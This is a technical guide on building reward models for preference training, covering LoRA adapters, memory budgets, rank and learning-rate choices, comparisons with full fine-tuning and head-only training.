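A scalar head is the better choice when policy training needs hundreds of thousands of scores, the prompts resemble the training data, and preferences depend mainly on tone, style or general helpfulness. These conditions fit most of the work on a general-purpose assistant, so the team should start with a scalar head. The probability of "Yes" is an alternative to test on the same data, since it needs about the same computation and no new head. An implicit reward makes sense mainly if the team already has a policy trained with DPO, and only after the team has tested the reward on reworded responses.

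A reasoning judge is worth using when a correct verdict requires working through a problem and no program can check the answer. It also suits teams that have little comparison data or are making a few important decisions. The team could use one to recheck the 2,000 pairs with the closest scores from its scalar model. At 27 seconds per pair, that would take 15 hours on one GPU.

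## How low-rank adaptation is applied to a reward model

After choosing a scalar head and the Bradley–Terry loss, the team has to decide whether to fine-tune every weight or freeze the backbone and train only a LoRA adapter.

### The low-rank correction

Most of a language model's weights are in matrices that turn one vector into another. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed replacing a pretrained matrix *W* with

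*W*′ = *W* + (α/*r*)*BA*.

Suppose *W* turns a vector of *k* numbers into one of *d* numbers. Then *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, and *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns. *A* reduces an input *x* to *r* numbers, and *B* expands those into *d* numbers. The network multiplies the result by α/*r* and adds it to *Wx*. Training changes *A* and *B* and leaves *W* fixed.

In a rank-1 example, *A* could be the single row (1, 2, 0) and *B* the single column (0.3, −0.1). Their product has the rows (0.3, 0.6, 0) and (−0.1, −0.2, 0), both multiples of *A*. The correction therefore responds to only one feature of the input, its first number plus twice its second. At rank 16 it can respond to 16 features. Hu and colleagues hypothesised that fine-tuning needs only a few such features, and found that a rank of one or two could be enough even in GPT-3, whose hidden states have 12,288 numbers.

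At the start of training, *B* is all zeros and *A* is random, so *BA* is zero and the backbone behaves exactly like the pretrained one. The gradient for *B* is proportional to *Ax* and the gradient for *A* is proportional to *B*, so if both matrices started at zero, neither would ever change. With a random *A*, the first step changes only *B*, and later steps change both.

The constant α scales the correction by a factor of α/*r*, which is 2 when α = 32 and *r* = 16. Hu and colleagues note that changing α has roughly the same effect as changing the learning rate when training with Adam, the usual optimiser, so there is little point in tuning both.

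Dividing by *r* lets the team change the rank without finding a new learning rate. The product *BA* is a sum of *r* rank-1 matrices, and the first training step changes each of them by the same amount on average. Dividing by *r* turns the sum into an average, whose expected size doesn't depend on the rank. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) reports that the best learning rate changed by a factor of less than two between rank 4 and rank 512. The learning curves for different ranks were also very similar early in training.

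### Counting the adapter's weights

A rank-*r* correction to a matrix with *k* inputs and *d* outputs has *r* × (*k* + *d*) weights. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has seven large matrices. Four are in attention, which moves information between tokens, and three are in the feed-forward part, which transforms each token's hidden state separately.

| Matrix | Inputs | Outputs | Adapter weights per unit of rank |
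|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 4,096 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Key | 4,096 | 1,024 | 5,120 |
| Value | 4,096 | 1,024 | 5,120 |
| Attention output | 4,096 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Feed-forward gate | 4,096 | 14,336 | 18,432 |
| Feed-forward up | 4,096 | 14,336 | 18,432 |
| Feed-forward down | 14,336 | 4,096 | 18,432 |
| One layer | | | 81,920 |

Over 32 layers, the total is 81,920 × 32, or about 2.6 million weights per unit of rank. A rank-16 adapter on all seven matrices therefore has 42 million weights. An adapter of the same rank on only the four attention matrices has 26,624 × 32 × 16, or 13.6 million. Hu and colleagues' best-known setting adapts only the query and value matrices, which would require 6.8 million.

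The backbone has 7.5 billion weights, with 6.98 billion in the layers and 0.53 billion in the table that converts tokens into vectors. The "8B" in the model's name also includes the language model's output layer, which the scalar head replaces. The 42 million adapter weights are about 0.56% of the backbone. Thinking Machines Lab gives slightly higher adapter weight counts for the same model, such as 3 million at rank 1, which fits the sum above if the lab also put an adapter on the output layer.

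### Memory

Adam keeps two running averages for every weight it trains, one of the gradient and one of its square. At 4 bytes each, the weight, its gradient and the two averages take 16 bytes. Training in 16-bit precision usually needs the same total, because the weight and gradient take only 2 bytes each, but the software also keeps a 4-byte copy of the weight. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) gives the same figure, 16 GB of GPU memory per billion weights, as a rule of thumb.

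Full fine-tuning of the team's reward model needs 7.5 billion weights × 16 bytes, or 120 GB, which is more than one 80 GB GPU holds. With LoRA, the frozen weights need no gradients or optimizer averages, so they take only 2 bytes each.

| Method | Frozen weights | Weights in training, with gradients and averages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | none | 120 GB | 120 GB |
| Rank-16 LoRA, 32-bit backbone | 30.0 GB | 0.7 GB | 30.7 GB |
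| Rank-16 LoRA, 16-bit backbone | 15.0 GB | 0.7 GB | 15.7 GB |
| Rank-16 LoRA, 4-bit backbone | 4.7 GB | 0.7 GB | 5.3 GB |

RewardTrainer, TRL's tool for training reward models, loads a model in 32-bit precision unless the user specifies otherwise, according to Hugging Face's current page for it. Loading the backbone in 16-bit precision instead saves the team 15 GB of memory.

These totals leave out activations, the intermediate results used to compute gradients. LoRA does little to reduce them, because the gradient must still pass back through the frozen layers to reach the adapters below. TRL therefore uses gradient checkpointing by default, which stores only the hidden states entering each layer and recomputes the rest when needed.

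For a text of 1,024 tokens, the stored hidden states take 1,024 × 4,096 × 2 bytes × 32 layers, or 0.27 GB. A pair has two texts, so a batch of eight pairs takes 4.3 GB, plus some working space for the layer being recomputed. At Skywork's limit of 16,384 tokens, a single pair could take 8.6 GB. If a batch doesn't fit, the team can use gradient accumulation, which means processing a few pairs at a time and adding up their gradients before each update.

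Lowering the rank is a poor way to save memory. Going from rank 16 to rank 8 would free only about 0.3 GB.

*QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) trains the adapter on top of a backbone compressed to about a quarter of its 16-bit size. It divides each weight matrix into blocks of 64 weights. If the largest absolute value in a block is 0.08, it divides all 64 weights by 0.08, so that they lie between −1 and 1. It then rounds each weight to the nearest of 16 fixed values, which can be recorded in four bits. The 16 values are closer together near zero, where most pretrained weights lie, so that each value is used about equally often.

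Each block also has to store its scale, which is 0.08 in this case. Storing the scales as 32-bit numbers would add half a bit per weight. Dettmers and colleagues compress the scales too, which cuts this to 0.127 bits per weight.

Before multiplying by one of these compressed matrices, the software converts it back to 16 bits, and it discards the converted copy afterwards. It does the same when passing gradients back to the adapter. The adapter's own weights stay at higher precision throughout.

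The 4.7 GB in the table is an estimate for software that compresses the layers and leaves the token table at 16 bits. Actual use is likely to be somewhat higher. Dettmers and colleagues measured 5.0 GB for the compressed weights of an older Llama model with 7 billion parameters. In the same test, the adapter took 26 MB, and the gradients with respect to the adapted layers' inputs took 567 MB with one text at a time and no checkpointing.

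The team doesn't need QLoRA if it has an 80 GB GPU. On a 24 GB card, a 16-bit backbone and a batch of eight pairs would take about 20 GB before counting working space, so the team would have to either use smaller batches or quantize the backbone with QLoRA.

LoRA saves less computation than memory. For each matrix, full fine-tuning does three multiplications that take about equal computation: one to compute the output, one to pass the gradient back to the input, and one to find the gradient of the matrix itself. LoRA skips the third and adds a little work for *A* and *B*. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that LoRA needs slightly over two thirds of the computation of full fine-tuning. With gradient checkpointing, both methods compute the output twice, so the ratio rises to about three quarters.

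### Training and saving the new head

When LoRA is used to change how a language model writes, all of the model's existing weights are pretrained, so it's safe to freeze them and train only the adapter. A reward model also has a new scalar head that starts with random weights, and this head should be trained in full. Using an adapter for the head wouldn't reduce the number of weights to train. In a model with a hidden size of 4,096, the head has 4,096 weights, and even a rank-1 adapter for it would have 4,097.

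The `modules_to_save` setting in Hugging Face's adapter library lists the parts of the network to train in full and store with the adapter. For a reward model built from an ordinary language model, the list should contain `score`, the Transformers library's name for the output head. The example on the RewardTrainer page includes this setting with a comment that it is important, and TRL's guide on another site lists it as a requirement.

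If the output head stays frozen at its random weights *w*, the adapter alone has to connect *w* to what the backbone learned in pretraining, because the two are unrelated. This problem is hard to notice because the loss can still fall, since the adapter can learn to move the hidden states of better responses along *w*.

The second problem appears when someone loads the finished model. The saved file contains the adapter but no head, so the software creates a new random one. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 1/64. The new head therefore picks up almost none of the differences that training created, and accuracy on held-out pairs drops to around 50%. This failure doesn't appear in the training log. The team can catch it by scoring 100 pairs at the end of training, loading the saved model in a new process with a different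 random seed, and checking that it gives the same scores.

If the team instead starts from an existing reward model, the head is already trained, so leaving it frozen is much less of a problem.

The learning rate matters for the head as well as for the adapter. Adam changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. Suppose the head's weights start with a magnitude of about 0.01 and training takes 500 steps. At a learning rate of 0.00001, which suits full fine-tuning, each weight can move by about 0.005 at most, so the head stays close to its random starting point. At 0.0001, each weight can move by up to about 0.05, which is enough for the head to learn a better direction.

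Some projects skip the adapter and train only the head. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on policy training, froze a 4-bit Llama model with 1 billion parameters and trained a two-layer head with about a million weights on 8,000 pairs. This takes little compute, but the head can only use what the frozen backbone already represents at the last token. The earlier results with frozen backbones suggest that this limits accuracy on pairs similar to the training data.

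A team can also train an adapter and a scalar head first, then add other heads to the adapted backbone. In *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter and a scalar head on 95,017 pairs for Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They then froze the backbone and adapter and trained five linear heads to predict ratings for accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, coverage and fidelity to context. Two language models had supplied the ratings for 9,400 of the pairs.

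The five outputs use hidden states from six layers, both at the end of the response and averaged over its tokens. The reward is the mean of the five predictions. On RewardBench 2, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 69.5, well below the 84.1 of Skywork's Llama model, which was trained on far more data. The design's advantage is that it partly explains each score without generating text.

### Which layers to adapt

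Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices, to keep the method simple and the adapter small. Later tests support adapting the feed-forward matrices too. When Dettmers and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to follow instructions, they needed adapters on every linear layer to match full fine-tuning.

Thinking Machines Lab compared adapters with about 0.25 billion weights on different layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Rank-128 adapters on the feed-forward matrices alone did better than rank-256 adapters on the attention matrices alone. Adding attention adapters to the feed-forward ones made no further difference. Raising an attention-only adapter's rank to 49 would give it 42 million weights, but they would probably be less useful there than in the feed-forward matrices.

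Both studies tested models trained to generate text, not reward models. But for the team, adapting all the layers takes only about 0.5 GB more than adapting attention alone, so there is little reason not to do it. In Hugging Face's library, the setting is `target_modules="all-linear"`.

### Which rank to use

The rank has to be high enough for the adapter to store what it can learn from the data. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer*, the guide to its training service, suggests at least as many adapter weights as there are response tokens in the training data. If both responses in each of the team's 16,500 training pairs are 400 tokens long, the data contains 13.2 million response tokens, and the adapter would need a rank of at least 6.

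This rule applies to training on text, where the model learns from every token. The team's 16,500 comparisons provide at most one bit each, and even a rank-1 adapter has about 160 weights for each of those bits. Thinking Machines Lab uses a similar count to explain why rank 1 was enough for reinforcement learning on maths problems, where each attempt also yields about one bit. By either measure, rank 16 is ample for the team, and the service's default of 32 would also be fine.

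Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, which explains how to reproduce the Thinking Machines results in TRL, recommends rank 256 for supervised fine-tuning and ranks 1 to 32 for reinforcement learning. Reward model training is supervised, but the amount of information in its labels is much closer to that in reinforcement learning, so the lower range is the better guide.

*Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) tested whether a rank can be too high, using a related problem. It trained a text-embedding model with the Bradley–Terry loss on 750 examples and measured accuracy on 11 datasets.

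| Rank | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 67.6 | 68.3 | 68.7 | 67.1 | 63.8 |

According to the paper, the decline occurred because the larger adapters had more weights than so little data could constrain and began to overwrite what the model had learned in pretraining. However, its experiments set α to three times the rank, which keeps the multiplier α/*r* at 3 and removes the division by *r* that makes different ranks comparable. With the same learning rate, the first update at rank 64 was therefore about four times as large as at rank 16. The decline may have come from a learning rate that was too high for rank 64 rather than from the adapter's size. The results also come from only one run per rank. If the team tries several ranks, it should keep α at 32 or tune the learning rate separately for each.

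DoRA is a variant of LoRA that splits each weight matrix into a magnitude and a direction, trains the magnitude directly and uses LoRA to change the direction. *Tiny Reward Models* tested it, along with freezing the lower layers, on encoders with 150 million and 400 million parameters. The best models for reasoning used DoRA, and the larger one reached 91.2% on RewardBench's reasoning pairs. The paper reports that DoRA clearly beat full fine-tuning on reasoning, but the best models for chat and safety didn't use it. The paper doesn't test each technique separately or compare DoRA with ordinary LoRA, so the team has no strong reason to prefer DoRA.

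### Learning rate and batch size

LoRA needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab tuned both methods on 14 Llama and Qwen models and found that LoRA's best rate was about 9.8 times as high. Preliminary evidence pointed to about 15 times for runs shorter than roughly 100 steps, because *B* starts at zero and takes time to grow. The company cannot fully explain the roughly tenfold difference. Its *LoRA Primer* warns that people often keep their old learning rate when they switch to LoRA, then conclude that LoRA works badly.

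RewardTrainer's default learning rate is 0.0001, ten times Llama 2's peak rate of 0.00001, but the RewardTrainer page recommends about 0.001 for adapters. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) trained a LoRA reward model at only 0.00001 for two epochs. It deliberately limited training to avoid a brittle reward, but a rate that low could easily leave both the adapter and the head undertrained.

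These recommendations differ by a factor of 100, and none comes with a published comparison on reward models. The team should try 0.0001, 0.0003 and 0.001 for one epoch each, and choose using both loss and accuracy on its 1,000 validation pairs. Accuracy on that many pairs has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so small differences in accuracy won't reliably show which run is better.

In a test on 10,000 reasoning examples, Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA fell further behind full fine-tuning as the batch size grew, and that raising the rank didn't help. Based on this result, Hugging Face recommends in its guide keeping batches below 32. Llama 2's batches of 512 pairs would therefore be a poor choice for training a reward model with LoRA.

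Batches of 16 pairs would give about 1,030 updates in one epoch. Gradients from 16 pairs are much noisier than those from 16 long reasoning examples, because a pair has only one label while a long reasoning example has thousands of tokens to predict. A reward model may therefore do better with somewhat larger batches than the recommendation allows. The team could compare batches of 16 and 64 after choosing a learning rate, then adjust the rate again if the larger batch looks promising.

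### Merging the adapter

After training, the team can compute *W* + (α/*r*)*BA* once for each matrix and store the result in place of *W*. The merged network has the same shape as the original backbone, so it scores responses as fast as a fully fine-tuned model. Without merging, each adapted matrix requires two extra small multiplications. These add less than 1% to the arithmetic but can slow scoring by more than that, because GPUs handle many small operations inefficiently.

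The scalar head needs no merging because training updated its weights directly. The team has to save it with the merged backbone and should check again that the scores are unchanged after reloading.

Merging can change scores, though usually only slightly. The common 16-bit format keeps only two or three significant digits, so a correction smaller than about 0.2% of the weight it changes is lost to rounding. With QLoRA, the adapter also learned to correct the compressed backbone, including its rounding errors, so merging it into the original 16-bit weights produces a different model from the one that was trained. The team should measure accuracy on its validation pairs again after merging and use the merged model only if accuracy is about the same.

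The separate adapter is also worth keeping, since it takes about 84 MB at 16 bits, compared with 15 GB for the merged model. Merging is best for a single reward model that has to score hundreds of thousands of responses, but adapters that share one backbone have to stay separate.

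## How low-rank adaptation compares with full fine-tuning

A rank-16 adapter trains about 0.6% of the weights in the team's reward model. Only one large study, from 2024, appears to have directly tested whether freezing the rest makes a reward model less accurate. The other evidence comes from related tasks.

### Google's test on reward models

In *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues (2024) trained reward models at Google with both low-rank adaptation and full fine-tuning. They used three sizes of PaLM 2, an older Google language model, and Gemini Pro, which also reads images. They put adapters only on the attention matrices, and these adapters amounted to less than 0.1% of the weights in the large models.

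The table gives accuracy for PaLM 2 S, the largest of the three sizes. The tasks were to pick the less harmful of two chatbot replies, the more popular of two Reddit answers and the better of two summaries, and to judge actions in phone apps. The averages are simple means of the four columns.

| Training | Harmlessness | Reddit answers | Summaries | Phone actions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
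| Full fine-tuning | 76.6 | 83.2 | 78.7 | 93.1 | 82.9 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 75.0 | 81.3 | 77.0 | 92.2 | 81.4 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 79.1 | 81.6 | 77.3 | 92.0 | 82.5 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 78.7 | 82.2 | 79.7 | 91.2 | 83.0 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 76.0 | 80.9 | 77.2 | 90.8 | 81.2 |

Sidahmed and colleagues conclude that LoRA matches full fine-tuning. Rank 4 matches it on average, but rank 4 is the best of four ranks, and picking the best of four results biases the comparison in LoRA's favor. The mean across all four ranks is 0.9 points below full fine-tuning.

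The differences between ranks look mostly like noise. Harmlessness accuracy varies by 4.1 points, and the highest rank has the lowest score. Only the phone task improves steadily with rank, by 1.4 points in total. The study gives one figure per setting, so we can't tell how much a second run would have differed. On Reddit answers, full fine-tuning beat all four adapters by 1.0 to 2.3 points, which is more than sampling error on about 18,400 test pairs can explain. But with the next smaller model, a rank-8 adapter beat full fine-tuning by 0.6 points on the same task.

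The smallest PaLM 2 model scored 0.9 to 2.4 points lower with LoRA than with full fine-tuning on three of the four tasks, and higher on the fourth, phone actions. Gemini Pro, which answered questions about images, scored 0.6 to 1.2 points lower with LoRA at every rank from 1 to 32.

LoRA saved a good deal of memory and time:

| Task | Peak memory, compared with full fine-tuning | Training speed, compared with full fine-tuning |
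|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 43% | 1.6 times |
| Reddit answers | 48% | 1.5 times |
| Summaries | 50% | 1.7 times |
| Phone actions | 56% | 1.9 times |
| Questions about images | 74% | 1.15 times |

These memory savings are smaller than those calculated earlier for weights and optimiser averages, because peak memory also includes activations. Both methods needed about the same number of training steps, so faster steps made the runs shorter.

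Sidahmed and colleagues ran their learning-rate searches on reward models, which makes the results useful to the team. For harmlessness, the best rate was 0.0002 with LoRA and 0.00001 with full fine-tuning. For summaries, it was 0.0001 with LoRA and again 0.00001 with full fine-tuning. Both LoRA rates are well below the 0.001 that Hugging Face recommends for adapters, although Sidahmed and colleagues tried nothing above 0.0005 on these tasks. Reddit answers didn't fit the pattern, since full fine-tuning of the largest PaLM 2 model worked best at 0.0001 and the best LoRA rate varied between 0.00002 and 0.0002 depending on the rank.

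The study has two important limits. Its test sets came from the same sources as its training data, and Sidahmed and colleagues say that generalisation needs further work. The study also can't show whether a LoRA reward model is easier for a policy to exploit than a fully fine-tuned one, because it used one fixed reward model per dataset to keep its comparison of LoRA and fully fine-tuned policies fair.

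### When adapters keep up

In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab compared the two methods under tighter controls, but on models that write text. It trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models for one epoch on an instruction-following dataset and a reasoning dataset, using ranks from 1 to 512 and searching for the best learning rate in every setting. The lab measured loss instead of benchmark scores because loss is less noisy.

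High-rank adapters and full fine-tuning had almost the same learning curves. Lower-rank adapters followed the same curve at first, but the lower the rank, the sooner they fell behind. They then kept improving more slowly, so running out of capacity only makes LoRA less efficient.

In reinforcement learning on maths problems, even rank 1 matched full fine-tuning, and LoRA worked well over a wider range of learning rates.

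LoRA's trouble with large batches is easy to avoid, because both methods reached their lowest loss with small ones.

Attention-only adapters underperformed in reinforcement learning as well as in supervised fine-tuning. The lab tentatively suggests that this is because the layers with the most weights have the most influence on what a model learns early in fine-tuning. In Llama 3.1 8B, the feed-forward matrices hold about 81% of the weights in each layer, and an attention-only adapter leaves them unchanged.

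This seems to conflict with Google's results, in which LoRA did nearly as well as full fine-tuning despite adapting only attention, but three things could explain the difference. First, the 0.9-point average shortfall may be a real penalty that Google's accuracy figures are too noisy to confirm. Second, Google trained long enough for a slow-learning adapter to catch up. On harmlessness, it ran 5,000 steps with batches of 128 pairs, or about 15 passes over 42,000 comparisons, and then kept the best checkpoint. Third, Google never tried feed-forward adapters, which might have done better. The team has only enough data for about 1,000 small updates in one epoch, so it has more reason than Google had to adapt every layer.

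### How much the labels can hold

Thinking Machines Lab explains its rank-1 result by comparing the information in the training signal with the adapter's capacity. Training on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts each supplied roughly 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter has about 3 million weights, and the lab cites earlier work in which networks stored about 2 bits per weight. At that rate, the adapter could store about 6 million bits, far more than the training supplied.

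At that rate, a rank-1 adapter for the team could hold about 5.2 million bits, 260 times as many as its 20,000 comparisons can contain. By the same measure, rank 5 would be enough for all 26 million of Skywork's curated pairs. This is an inference that nobody seems to have tested on reward models.

The figure of 2 bits per weight comes from synthetic data and very long training, so an adapter may store much less in practice. This hardly matters for the team, given the margin of 260.

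More seriously, the count measures how much a network can store, not how well it generalises. A network could memorise all 20,000 labels and still do no better than chance on new pairs. Full fine-tuning has even more capacity to memorise. Many settings of the weights fit the same labels, and the two methods may find settings that score responses to unfamiliar prompts differently.

The argument also depends on the backbone already representing whatever the annotators cared about. If they preferred correct tax advice and the backbone encodes little tax law, 20,000 bits are too few to add that knowledge with either method. So if the team's LoRA model performs worse than a fully fine-tuned one, a shortage of adapter weights is unlikely to be the cause. The learning rate, the batch size and the choice of layers are more likely causes.

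### Comparisons from 2026

No newer head-to-head test on reward models seems to have appeared, but several 2026 papers make the comparison on similar tasks.

The most careful comparison of low-rank adaptation with full fine-tuning is *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, by Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026). They trained models with 400 million parameters to label a user's prompt as safe or unsafe, using 29,095 examples and 15 random seeds per setting. As in a reward model, most of their networks had a new output head on a pretrained backbone, and each example supplied one label.

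They began with conventional learning rates, 0.0002 for LoRA and 0.00002 for full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning scored 2.1 points higher than LoRA with an encoder and 2.8 points higher with a decoder, the left-to-right kind of model that most reward models use. They then searched for the best learning rate for each method on the encoder. LoRA rose from 82.6% to 84.4%, while full fine-tuning scored 84.1%. The 0.3-point difference was well inside the 2-point margin they had set in advance for calling the methods equivalent. They didn't repeat the search for the decoder.

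On the validation data, using the conventional learning rate instead of each method's best rate lowered LoRA's score by 3.4 points and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2. A comparison that uses standard settings for both methods can therefore make LoRA look worse than it is. LoRA's larger drop may be partly because Alderete and colleagues multiplied the adapter's output by 16, while the team's settings (α = 32 at rank 16) multiply it by 2. A larger multiplier acts much like a higher learning rate, so their best LoRA rate of 0.00005 corresponds very roughly to 0.0004 for the team.

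At the conventional learning rates, the gap was wider on unfamiliar prompts. The fully fine-tuned encoder led by 5.8 points on a set of artificial jailbreaks and ordinary requests. It also flagged fewer harmless but alarming-looking prompts as unsafe (27%, against 38% with LoRA). A poorly chosen learning rate may explain the wider gap too, but the gap is a good reason for the team to compare methods on prompts unlike its training data.

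Alderete and colleagues also trained decoders to write "safe" or "unsafe" followed by a one-sentence reason. Adding the reason raised LoRA's accuracy from 78.7% to 82.7%, matching full fine-tuning. A filler sentence of the same length didn't help. Since the verdict comes first, the model can stop before writing the reason when speed matters. A team whose annotators explain their choices could try training a generative reward model to write the verdict first and then the reason.

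*ZOOWORK-SHOPRANKER* (Xue, Liu and Hu, 2026) uses the Bradley–Terry loss to train a model that ranks products for online shoppers, which makes the model close to a reward model. Language models labelled its roughly 4,400 core pairs. The table gives accuracy for the 0.6-billion-parameter version. "Hard" pairs are pairs of products that the shop's existing search engine had ranked next to each other.

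| Training | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | Hard pairs, described in prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.7 | 72.6 | 71.2 |
| LoRA on attention, rank 16 | 78.3 | 73.9 | 71.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 77.7 | 73.0 | 71.0 |

Xue and colleagues conclude that LoRA matches or slightly beats full fine-tuning, but their evidence is weak because neither method improved the model much. Both used the same recipe, with a learning rate of 0.000005, which is very low for LoRA. The 8-billion-parameter version gained 3.4 to 4.3 points with the same kind of LoRA adapter, but the paper reports no full fine-tuning at that size.

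LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning in one of the experiments in *Judging the Judges* (2026), which trained policies on scores from language-model judges. With the best reward, which combined several judges, a rank-32 adapter on all layers scored about 3 points lower. With a single judge, the two methods scored almost the same, at 0.295 and 0.296. The paper suggests that the adapter may have lacked capacity. But by the bit count, a rank-32 adapter should have had enough capacity, so it may have learned more slowly within a fixed budget. Its responses were also a quarter to half as long as those from full fine-tuning.

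### Changes to the weights and forgetting

A model trained with LoRA and one trained with full fine-tuning can score the same on a test and still have different weights. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) examined the weight matrices that each method produces. Any matrix can be written as a sum of rank-1 matrices, each with its own direction and size. The largest of these components still resembled the pretrained ones after full fine-tuning, but after LoRA some of the largest were new, with directions nearly perpendicular to the pretrained ones. Shuttleworth and colleagues call these new components "intruder dimensions".

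Fine-tuning on a narrow task usually makes a model worse at predicting the kind of text it was pretrained on, which researchers call forgetting. LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning, and Shuttleworth and colleagues traced most of its forgetting to the intruder dimensions. When they shrank those dimensions after training, the model became significantly better at predicting pretraining text and lost very little accuracy on its new task.

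Less forgetting should help a reward model judge unfamiliar responses, for the same reason that adding a text-generation loss does. But nobody appears to have measured forgetting in reward models trained by the two methods. An adapter that preserves pretrained knowledge could also preserve the value biases that come with it.

Low-rank adapters forget less than full fine-tuning, but they may also learn less. Alderete and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Biderman and colleagues in which adapters of rank 16 and 64 trailed full fine-tuning of Llama 2 7B on code and mathematics. Rank 256 closed the gap for instruction tuning, but not for continued pretraining on much larger amounts of text. Capturing 90% of the variation in full fine-tuning's weight changes would have required a rank 10 to 100 times that of a typical adapter. Preference datasets are much smaller than those in the study, so this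 weakness should matter less for the team.

Repeated training is a more practical concern. When Shuttleworth and colleagues fine-tuned a LoRA model on one task after another, intruder dimensions built up, and such models tended to do worse. If the team collects another 6,000 comparisons from its first trained policy, training a new adapter from the original backbone on all the data would be safer than merging the old adapter and training a second one on top.

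### Training only the head

Training only the output head, on hidden states saved from a frozen backbone, takes the least compute. For 20,000 comparisons, the last-token states take up about 0.33 GB at 16 bits. According to *Reusing Embeddings* (2025), models typically train on stored vectors like these in one to five minutes on a machine without a GPU. If the same network also generated the responses, it has already computed the hidden states.

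Training is also easier to get right. With a linear head and a small penalty on large weights, the loss has a single minimum, so the result doesn't depend on the starting point. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, tried 540 combinations of learning rate and other settings for such a head. Choosing among them changed the benchmark score by only 0.03 points.

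But the head can use only what the frozen backbone already represents in a simple form. By the rule of 2 bits per weight, a head with 4,096 weights holds about 8,000 bits, which may be fewer than the team's labels contain. The head is therefore unlikely to memorise the labels, and it may not be able to learn everything useful in them. This limit can be severe. After three epochs, the small model in *OR Else* ranked only 60% to 61% of its own training pairs correctly. Its backbone was much smaller than the team's and heavily compressed, so the team could expect better results.

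The benefit of full fine-tuning also depends on the kind of comparison data. Li and colleagues built reward models for image descriptions from frozen Qwen3-VL backbones. They made most of their training pairs by changing a detail in a real caption, such as the color of a fence. On these pairs, a frozen backbone did as well as full fine-tuning. On 15,000 pairs from an existing preference dataset, unfreezing the backbone raised benchmark accuracy by 11 points, to 61.3%. Responses in ordinary preference data differ in many ways at once, which may be why a linear head on fixed features struggled. The team's comparisons resemble that dataset much more than they resemble edited captions.

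When the backbone stays frozen, reading the reward from an earlier layer may work better than reading it from the last one. For the 8-billion-parameter model, which has 36 layers, Li and colleagues got the best results 12 layers below the top. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the best layer beat the last one by 5.8 points. The top layers of a pretrained model prepare it to predict the next token, so information about response quality may be easier to read from lower layers.

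The choice of layer mattered far less in *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, where Wang and colleagues had already trained an adapter with the preference loss. Using six layers instead of only the last added 0.8 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.2 for the larger one. Preference training had probably moved the useful information to the last layer, where the scalar head reads it.

The same paper measured what the adapter contributes. The table gives average scores on four benchmarks.

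| Design | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter with an ordinary scalar head | 61.3 | 62.5 |
| Unadapted backbone with five rating heads | 64.7 | 66.0 |
| Adapter, then five rating heads | 66.0 | 68.1 |

Adapting the backbone first added 1.3 and 2.1 points. Surprisingly, heads on an unadapted backbone beat a LoRA reward model trained on 95,017 pairs. But the rating heads were trained on language models' detailed ratings, while the LoRA model was trained only on which response won, so the result is better evidence for the value of detailed labels than for freezing the backbone.

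A larger head can recover some of what a linear one misses. *IntelliAsk* (2026) scores research questions with a frozen 20-billion-parameter model, gpt-oss-20b. Each quality it rates has its own small transformer head, which takes the hidden states of the last 50 tokens as input. These heads worked better than plain feed-forward ones and need only about 300 MB of GPU memory.

Head-only training can also update a finished reward model. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) retrains only the head while the policy is learning, because retraining the whole reward model would take too much compute. It cites earlier findings that retraining a network's last layer on a smaller dataset can make the network much more robust.

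*Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025) describes head-only training as common when compute or data is scarce, or as a baseline before full fine-tuning. Using it as a baseline suits the team best. In an afternoon, the team could train heads on stored hidden states from several layers, and then measure how many points a LoRA adapter adds. If the adapter adds almost nothing, the team should check the learning rate and whether the software saved the trained head.

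A full fine-tuning run is worth adding only if the GPUs are available, and the team would need to tune its learning rate as carefully as LoRA's. Even then, the 1,000 validation pairs may be too few to show which method is more accurate. If the two models ranked 10% of those pairs differently, the difference in their accuracy would have a standard error of about 1 percentage point, which is as large as the average gap in Google's study.

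## Testing a trained reward model and finding its faults

A trained reward model gives any text a score, even when it has no sound basis for one. The team should start with the easiest tests, which are accuracy on held-out pairs, calibration and public benchmarks. Tests on the policy's own responses and on specially edited responses take more work, but they better predict problems in policy training.

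### Held-out accuracy and its margin of error

The standard error of an accuracy *a* measured on *n* pairs is √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*). If the team's model ranks 72% of its 1,000 validation pairs correctly, the standard error is 1.4 points. The 95% margin of error is about twice that, or 2.8 points, so the true accuracy could be 70% or 74%. On the 500 test pairs, the margin is 3.9 points. Halving the margin requires four times as many pairs.

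Each test pair has five judgements, so the team can measure accuracy against both single judgements and the majority vote. A model that matches 72% of single judgements should match about 80% of majority votes if annotators disagree only through random error, and about 72% if opinion is evenly split on the disputed pairs.

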